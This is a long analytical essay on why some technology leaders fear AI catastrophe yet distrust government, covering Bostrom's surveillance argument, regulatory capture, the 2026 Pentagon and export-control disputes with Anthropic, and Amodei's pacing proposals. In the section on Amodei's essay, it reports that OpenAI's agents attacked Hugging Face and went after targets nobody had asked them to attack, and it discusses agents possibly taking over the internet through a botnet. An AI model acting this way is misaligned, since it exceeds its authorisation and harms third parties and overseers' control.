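Thiel told the Hoover Institution that a government determined to stop dangerous AI would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". That exaggerates the monitoring needed for today's frontier models, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which officials can find without reading anyone's messages. SB 1047 would have made operators of very large computing clusters check the identity of some customers, and SB 53 requires no monitoring of computer users.

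The argument becomes stronger as computing gets cheaper. A capability that needs a huge data centre today may need a small one in a few years, and later perhaps only a machine that an individual can afford. To keep everyone from using that capability, a government would have to watch more and more people. Open-weight models make this problem arise sooner, because anyone who has downloaded one can run it in private. An agency set up to inspect a few data centres would already have staff and legal powers that could be expanded, and its officials would have little reason to announce that the danger had passed.

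The best-known argument for accepting such surveillance is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Keeping the method secret would fail because other scientists would rediscover it, and threats of punishment would fail because, among billions of people, a few would use the bomb whatever happened to them.

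In such a world, police would have to catch people while they were still preparing an attack, and every country would have to take part. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Thiel treats Bostrom as an advocate of world government, but Bostrom's claim is conditional. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in economic output lasting over a decade. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis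 is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether surveillance would be worth its dangers overall.

Bostrom describes much the same dangers as Thiel. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and a surveillance system kept ready for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests that people who want to reduce the risk begin with narrow measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff.

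The main disagreement is therefore over whether any invention could make mass surveillance necessary. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Someone who thinks a black ball is likely but still rejects surveillance would need another protection, such as vaccines that researchers develop faster than attackers can make new viruses.

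### Rules that protect the largest companies

Andreessen's manifesto lists regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies. Capture can happen without bribery because a rule may matter a great deal to a few companies but very little to each member of the public, so the companies send lawyers and lobbyists while hardly anyone else takes part. Officials also depend on the companies for technical information, and some hope to work for them later. The resulting rules may require things that established companies already do and newcomers cannot afford.

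Sincere campaigners can make regulatory capture easier. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. Similarly, people who fear AI might win public support for licensing rules that mainly benefit companies that already hold licences. The consequences could be unusually serious for frontier AI, because the protected companies might control a technology that much of the economy depends on.

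Regulatory capture is a reason to examine each rule, but it does not show that every rule protects incumbents. Most large AI companies opposed SB 1047, and SB 53 places most of its duties on high-revenue developers.

People who distrust regulators but accept that AI may harm third parties can support legal liability instead. Under liability, companies don't need an official's permission to enter the market. A company that harms nobody pays no damages, and courts examine actual events instead of predictions. This fits the libertarian principle that people may do as they like until they injure someone else.

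Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed what the company owns and there might be no working court afterwards. Lawmakers could require developers to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the developers. But a start-up that no insurer would cover could not operate, so insurance might become a private form of licensing. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors, cited liability as one of its reasons for opposing SB 1047.

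### What regulators cannot know

Andreessen also relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. Information about what people want and what things cost is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and prices bring it together in a way no planner can. A regulator deciding whether to approve an AI model would similarly have to predict who would use it, for what, and with what benefits, before anyone had tried it.

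Regulators may also have an incentive to be too cautious. The public blames an official who approves a harmful product, but rarely notices the benefits of one that the official blocked. Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He blames its limited use on the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until good evidence shows it is safe, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" of his lifetime. He is probably wrong that the principle was invented to stop nuclear power, since scholars usually trace it to West German environmental policy. But the example is serious, because countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal, which produces deadly smoke.

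Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, cited the internet of the 1990s to Congress as a more positive example. It supports light regulation of frontier models less well, because few people at the time thought a website could help someone cause mass deaths.

Hayek's argument about officials' ignorance works best where prices carry the relevant information. The price of an AI model does not include the danger to people who never buy it, so buyers and sellers can't judge that danger from prices any better than officials can. The developer may know more than anyone else but have little reason to share it. Officials' ignorance is therefore a poor argument against requiring companies to disclose their tests and accidents.

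Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Kevin Frazier proposed a way to inform the government without a new law. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, they suggested that labs could agree to share models that have new capabilities with a Commerce Department testing centre a few weeks before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have done something similar since 2024. The plan's weakness is that a lab in a hurry could decline.

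### Lives lost to delay

In his October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He expects AI to reduce deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. In January 2026, his firm re-released a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

Andreessen's basic argument is sound. If AI would lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 people a day, each day of delay means 1,000 more deaths, even though nobody can name the victims. But calling the delay murder ignores intention, and the accusation would apply equally to opponents of regulation like Andreessen if they blocked a safety rule that would have prevented a disaster.

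Thiel objects to delay on political grounds. He told the Hoover Institution that not developing dangerous technologies is in some sense even more dangerous than developing them, because people in an economy without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and their society would become more totalitarian. This is a reason to fear a general halt to technology, but it hardly applies to rules like SB 53, which leave companies free to develop and release models.

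Accidents can delay a technology too. Public opposition to nuclear power grew after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so Andreessen's example also gives some support to people who want to prevent an early AI disaster.

### A state monopoly on AI

Tyrants have needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people could sometimes refuse. A government that alone controlled very capable AI might need far fewer of them, so it would be harder to resist or overthrow. A state monopoly on AI would then be a catastrophic risk in itself, although it falls outside SB 53's definition of the term.

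Licensing could lead towards such a monopoly without anyone intending it. If only two or three companies are allowed to build frontier models, a government can control the technology by pressuring those companies. The James Madison Institute warns that a later administration will use any such "choke point" as a tool of political power, whatever its designers intended. Andreessen has accused Biden's officials of wanting this kind of concentrated industry.

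Thiel is an awkward spokesman for this argument because Palantir, which he helped found, sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that the Antichrist could use that software. Reason reports that Thiel also praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s for acting as a "rogue thing" outside the State Department. He seems to fear a state without rivals more than powerful states.

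Power could be just as concentrated if AI were left unregulated. A few private labs could end up with the same capabilities, and a government could still take over those labs. Whistleblower protection and legal limits on the state's own use of AI might reduce the danger without restricting who may build a model.

A disaster might also bring harsher powers than any rule now under discussion. Reason links Thiel's lectures to *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that governments grow in emergencies and do not fully shrink afterwards. If Higgs is right, preventing an AI catastrophe also protects liberty. Bostrom predicts that if an easily made weapon had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse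 one built in a panic. Thiel would answer, correctly, that leaders can exploit the fear of a disaster before it happens.

### When would a safety rule do more harm than good?

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rule would cut that to 4.5%. If the rule also increases the risk of an equally bad tyranny by more than half a percentage point, it does more harm than good.

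The table applies the same calculation to five people's beliefs about one rule. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Belief | Risk of catastrophe without the rule | Share of that risk removed | Reduction in risk | Added risk of tyranny | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| AI and government are both dangerous | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
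| Government is the greater danger | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| The rule would hardly work | 5% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| AI is barely dangerous | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.09 |

The last three people all oppose the rule but would need different evidence to change their minds. Thiel gives no figures, but his argument is closest to the third row. He also partly sympathizes with the fourth, since he thinks AI might still "go mad" under a world government. Andreessen belongs in the fifth row.

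The two sides also disagree about whether tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe. If it were half as bad, the rule in the example could add up to one percentage point to the risk of tyranny before it did more harm than good. People have overthrown many tyrannies, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Thiel would reply that a world state might also be permanent, because it would leave no free country from which to organise resistance.

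An estimate of how much a regulation raises the risk of tyranny must also account for the risk without it. If a regulation directly adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk but prevents disasters that would have led to emergency rule in 0.1% of cases, it adds only 0.1 points overall. If it prevents enough such disasters, it makes tyranny less likely.

How much the harm from delay matters depends on the size of the catastrophe. If AI might kill all 8 billion people, cutting that risk by half a percentage point saves 40 million lives on average. A six-month delay to treatments that would save a million people a year leads to 500,000 deaths, which is far fewer. But if the catastrophe would kill one million people, the same cut in risk saves only 5,000 lives on average, and the delay leads to 100 times as many deaths.

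The numbers also depend on the rule. A duty to publish safety plans might remove only 2% of a 5% risk, or 0.1 percentage points, but it would add almost nothing to the risk of tyranny. Worldwide surveillance might remove half the 5% risk, or 2.5 points, but add much more than that to the risk of tyranny. Someone could therefore consistently support SB 53 and still regard Bostrom's surveillance tags as a nightmare.

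### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Nobody can measure most of these inputs, but two federal actions in 2026 give some evidence of how officials use discretion over an AI company. The first began as a contract dispute. Anthropic let the military use Claude but prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

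The department was free to stop buying Claude, as any customer would be, but the designation also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth's first public announcement had been much broader, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. Ball called the government's treatment of Anthropic "corporate murder", according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued that Congress should probably repeal the supply chain law, even if it might be useful against foreign companies, because officials had shown that they could not use it responsibly.

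Federal judges disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. In August Judge Rita Lin of California found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its criticism, and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of supply chain risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

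On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

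The dispute supports the fear of state control over AI. Officials used a 2018 procurement security law against an American company that refused to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and one court allowed it. But the dispute is poor evidence against AI safety rules, because the government would still have had that power if every AI safety law had been repealed. The restrictions the Pentagon objected to were themselves safety rules of a sort, which a private company had written to limit what the state could do with its model.

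### The June export-control order

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones. The government did not publish the order at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*.

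The department withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company restored access the next day (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). The administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS.

An administration that had promised minimal regulation was now deciding who could use new models, although its executive order that month had created only a voluntary review. Another article in Just Security argued that mandatory licensing would need a statute, and that courts would quickly block it without one. Officials could achieve much the same result through export law. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the supposedly voluntary framework as licensing in practice,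 and reports that the administration finalised it in August without publishing it.

This is good evidence for the libertarian warning that officials can stretch a vague power to cover new purposes. It does not show that the concern about Anthropic's models was baseless, and the company's extra safeguards may even have made the models safer. Nor does it show that the control, which lasted less than three weeks, would have become permanent.

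It also leaves open whether a proper law would work better. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, hired no experts to prepare for them, and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" of approvals. He attributed some of the arbitrariness to the neglect of AI safety. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's similar view that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute.

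A libertarian could reply that the same officials would run that process and might ignore its limits. This reply is strongest against laws that let officials block a model. SB 53 doesn't give California's attorney general that power, so an official who wanted to use SB 53 to punish a lab would have to persuade a court that the lab had broken the law.

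## Why do some technology leaders fear AI catastrophe but distrust government?

Thiel and some of the people who build AI believe both that it might kill millions of people and that officials would handle the danger badly. Some fear what a state would do with control over AI, while others mainly think government is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

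Leaders who fear AI catastrophe but distrust government have proposed remedies that would give government very different roles, and several have switched from one remedy to another.

| Position | Example | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build the technology first, and more safely | Musk launches xAI, July 2023 | Little or none |
| Rely on company commitments | Six companies sign a White House accord, September 2026 | Brings companies together but sets no penalties |
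| Spread defensive technology | Buterin's "d/acc" essay, November 2023 | Supports research, with an emergency brake at most |
| Accept narrow rules, oppose broad ones | xAI signs only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, July 2025 | Collects information and enforces a few duties |
| Ask government to coordinate a slowdown | Amodei's first essay on pacing, September 2026 | Sets or permits a common pace |

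### Building AI in order to make it safer

Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not want Google alone to control advanced AI. Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021, and Musk launched xAI two years later. Each argued that a careful company could do more good by competing than by standing aside.

Amodei calls his version of this idea a "Race to the Top". When new employees told him they had chosen Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He recalls that those companies soon took more interest in the practice. The method relies on competition for staff and customers, rather than a regulator, to spread safety practices. But a practice that helps a company recruit may not prevent disasters, and the evidence for the method is Amodei's own recollection.

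He also admits that a company has the most influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's safety practices fall far short of what is needed. The history of these companies supports him on the second race, since people who feared somebody else's AI have now founded three more competitors.

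### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder who supported SB 1047, set out another approach in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology had made life much better, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. Buterin wanted to speed up inventions that make it easier to protect people rather than those that make it easier to attack them. He called this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" for acceleration.

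Buterin's examples of defensive technology include air filters and faster vaccines against pandemics, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. Where defence is easy, people can stay safe without a powerful ruler, which he illustrates with mountainous Switzerland. The approach therefore appeals to people who fear both disasters and governments. If a released virus could infect hardly anyone, the state would have less reason to watch every laboratory.

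Buterin distrusts large companies too. In nine Twitter polls, he asked his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by a single group, naming a different company, government or international body each time. A majority chose the delay in every poll. His followers are not a representative sample, but the polls show that people enthusiastic about technology may still accept a slowdown if the alternative is concentrated power.

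Defences take time to build, and they may not work against an AI more capable than the defenders. Buterin addressed this problem in a second essay in January 2025. He suggested making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If liability was not enough, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. The same authorisation would cover every chip, so nobody could switch off only an enemy's machines. Even a plan designed to avoid central control therefore needed a global authority with a single power in an emergency.

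### Narrow rules

A narrow rule gives officials information without letting them decide what a company may build. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei still thought that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also distrusted his own industry, and named AI companies themselves as a risk in the same essay (discussed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

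xAI drew a similar line in Europe. When it signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, it refused the chapters on transparency and copyright and complained that other parts of the rules would harm innovation. The position is coherent, because a company can accept duties aimed at catastrophe and reject the rest. Its weakness is that disclosure may reveal a dangerous model without giving anyone the power to stop it.

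### Altman, from licences to pacing

Altman wrote on his blog in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that all governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license work on AI above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also proposed independent audits. OpenAI added that month that models below a significant capability threshold should need neither licences nor audits.

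Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Licensing a developer differs from approving each of its products, but an agency that can revoke a licence has much the same power. Altman still accepted light federal rules. On 12 September 2026, he publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier".

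His business interests fit all three positions. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old and had no close competitor, so licences would have cost the company little and might have kept rivals out. By 2025, several companies had caught up, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, and the Trump administration was treating AI as a race. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and members of Congress were demanding action.

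A sincere person could also have changed position this way, though, by concluding that the danger was still distant in 2025 but near in 2026. Altman never withdrew his warnings, so his view of how bad AI could be seems to have changed less than his circumstances did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision looks costly, but it is ambiguous evidence of sincerity because Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI commercially at the time, which would have made it a poor moment to list.

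### Musk, from the pause letter to "Dario is right"

Musk's warnings go back further and have changed less. In October 2014 he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" and suggested national or international oversight. In July 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before a disaster happened. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

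Elon Musk had registered a company called X.AI about two weeks before the letter calling for a pause appeared, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. That is a fair reason to doubt his motives in 2023, but it cannot explain what he said in 2014. When he launched the company in July 2023, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build AI well himself.

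Musk supported SB 1047 while campaigning for Trump. On his first day back in office, Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, including its reporting rules for the largest models. Evidently, either AI safety rules mattered less to Musk than other issues when he chose a candidate, or he expected to influence Trump's policy from inside the administration.

Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, so it was a surprise when he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay in September 2026. He had believed in the danger throughout, and the main change was in his position in the race. He asked for a pause when he was starting from nothing, built as fast as he could while he thought others would not stop, and endorsed a slowdown when Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead. A company that is behind has the most to gain from a general slowdown, but its leaders could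 also sincerely believe that only a general slowdown would work.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress but said this did not mean halting. Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to align them (make them reliably do what their developers intend) and to let outsiders confirm the results.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because there was nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a serious way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance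 of something going seriously wrong.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because models were helping to build their successors. And in July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this judgement. He also refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

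Amodei's plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Its safety reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

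Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, and find ways to check that each side complied.

Amodei acknowledged that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. By November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. The year or two he hoped to gain would therefore use up the whole lead, unless China slowed down too or export controls on chips held it back.

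### The replies

Musk answered within an hour and Altman soon after. That evening Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay's direction was correct but "the details need working through". Berkowitz pointed out that the labs had yet to agree on what "slow" meant or what the evaluators would do.

Sacks replied that night by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Two days later he told Bloomberg that companies had a basic duty to make their products safe and should not demand an antitrust exemption in return. He said it felt as if they were bargaining. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, adds that he would accept some narrow transparency and audit standards, as long as the auditors were truly independent of the labs.

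*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted the threat of lawsuits, rather than a system of official approval, to discipline AI companies. He shares the lab leaders' doubts about regulators but not their fear of catastrophe. "I think this is becoming a panic", he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Trump also dismissed the warnings about AI escaping control, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the labs use, played down the risks.

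The administration responded formally on 29 September, when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all attended the meeting. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such commitments suit people who distrust officials, and they can spread good habits, but a company that breaks one risks only embarrassment. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

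### Why a lab might not slow down alone

Sacks was right that no law stops a lab from slowing down. The leaders answer that a lab that slowed down alone would lose a great deal and achieve little while others raced ahead. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each participant does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Two hypothetical labs are competing for future profits worth 100 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 25% if both race. Each lab would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. A lab that races alone therefore expects 80 points of profit minus 15 for the risk, or 65. The other results are calculated the same way.

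| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 5, B gets 65 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 65, B gets 5 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

Lab A gains 20 points by racing, whatever lab B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 25 points each, although they would get 45 each if both slowed down. Promising to slow down does not solve the problem, because each lab gains by breaking its promise. A law that fined any racing lab more than 20 points would solve it, and both labs could sensibly ask for such a law while continuing to race until it passed.

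The example also shows when the excuse fails. Racing brings a lab 30 extra points of profit but raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If the lab would lose more than 300 points in a catastrophe, the added risk outweighs the profit, and the lab should slow down whatever its competitor does. Someone who truly expects human extinction ought to put the loss far above 300 points, so on these numbers Sacks's challenge is a good one.

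The leaders can avoid it by arguing that their own restraint would do little to reduce the risk. Suppose that one lab's slowdown cut the risk by only one percentage point, because a competitor would build the same dangerous model a few months later. The lab would then have to lose more than 3,000 points in a catastrophe before slowing down alone made sense. If the competitor were also more careless, slowing down might even raise the risk. The argument therefore depends largely on how much one lab's restraint lowers the risk for everybody, which nobody has measured. It is also convenient for every lab, since each can believe that it is the careful one.

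Countries face the same problem, because an American law would bind both labs in the table but not a third lab in China. This is why the essay's third step matters so much to the plan.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

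The court test would protect labs against unexplained orders like the one the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June, so it suits people who distrust officials. It would also make the power to block a model hard to use, because it is difficult to prove that a new model is about to cause a disaster. The best evidence may not appear until the disaster has begun.

### The November sequel

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed considerably more government power than the leaked draft did. His proposed legislation, which Parekh summarises, has five elements and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

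Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block release or further training. Outside evaluators would work inside every lab, as government supervisors do in banks. Labs would have to wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The law would also set capability thresholds that a model could not cross without matching gains in safety and security.

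Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement and would give people time to examine each model before it influenced the next.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He did not think compliance should protect a company from lawsuits. He partly agreed with Sacks that developers should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, but argued that liability alone would not ensure safety. Mowshowitz supported him on both points. These positions clearly differ from the leaked draft. The criticism may have changed Amodei's mind, or the essay may describe what he wants, while the draft reflected what he thought Congress would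 pass.

Amodei still rejected a general pause. He feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, thought its benefits were too large to give up, and believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed they could.

The company had meanwhile taken some steps alone, which he called experiments. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), it used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh adds that more than 100 other employees, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to safety and security.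 Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.

These steps can set a lab back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic will wait only 14 days before it uses a new model for research into greater capabilities, less than a quarter of the minimum wait he wants the law to require. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors. The model in the table would also predict this gap, since a lab will accept a longer delay if its competitors must accept the same one.

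Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, thought Amodei's offer to slow it down barely deserved comment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says that Amodei proposes slowing to 85. For the sake of argument, he supposes that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches the most dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

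### Self-interest and democratic control

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf's best evidence is that Anthropic went ahead with selling shares to the public. He also argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, which already did much of what it wanted the law to require of others.

He argues that bank supervisors have influence because the state sends them and can impose heavy fines, whereas a lab that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. He expects evaluators on ordinary salaries to want jobs at the labs, where entry-level posts can pay about $400,000, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. METR, the non-profit that examines Anthropic, has published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving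 nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This supports calls for a slowdown, but it also supports Amodei's own argument, so it is a poor test of METR's independence.

The request for an antitrust exemption attracted the most suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Companies legally allowed to agree to slow down could also use their meetings to divide up markets or keep out newcomers. The two-lab example shows why a sincere lab might want the exemption, but also that a cartel would want it. A law that set the pace would remove the need for private agreements, and by November Amodei was asking for such a law.

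Another objection is that the leaders distrust democracy more than they distrust regulators. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments. Karpf similarly objects to letting an industry design its own oversight, however good its leaders' intentions. Both have a point about September, when labs made the first commitments and their competitors were the first to applaud them.

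The charge fits some leaders better than others. Altman rejected government approval of new models when Congress seemed least likely to require it and supported pacing when Congress seemed most likely to act. This looks more like an effort to influence the rules than a settled view of who should make them. Musk has asked for public oversight since 2014 but helped elect a president who removed some of it. Amodei's November proposals would let officials block his company's products, allow states to add stricter rules and leave injured people free to sue. Someone whose main aim was to escape democratic control would be unlikely to ask for all three. The proposals would still suit a company that was ahead, however, and Anthropic's lobbyists had been offering Congress a weaker bill six weeks earlier.

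## Do AI researchers want different rules from founders and investors?

No one appears to have asked researchers, founders and investors the same survey questions about AI rules, so there is no measure of how far their views differ. Surveys of researchers alone suggest that more of them fear too little regulation than too much, but that they disagree about how serious the catastrophic risks are. The groups also overlap, since many founders of frontier AI labs are researchers, including Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders.

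### Experts who want more regulation

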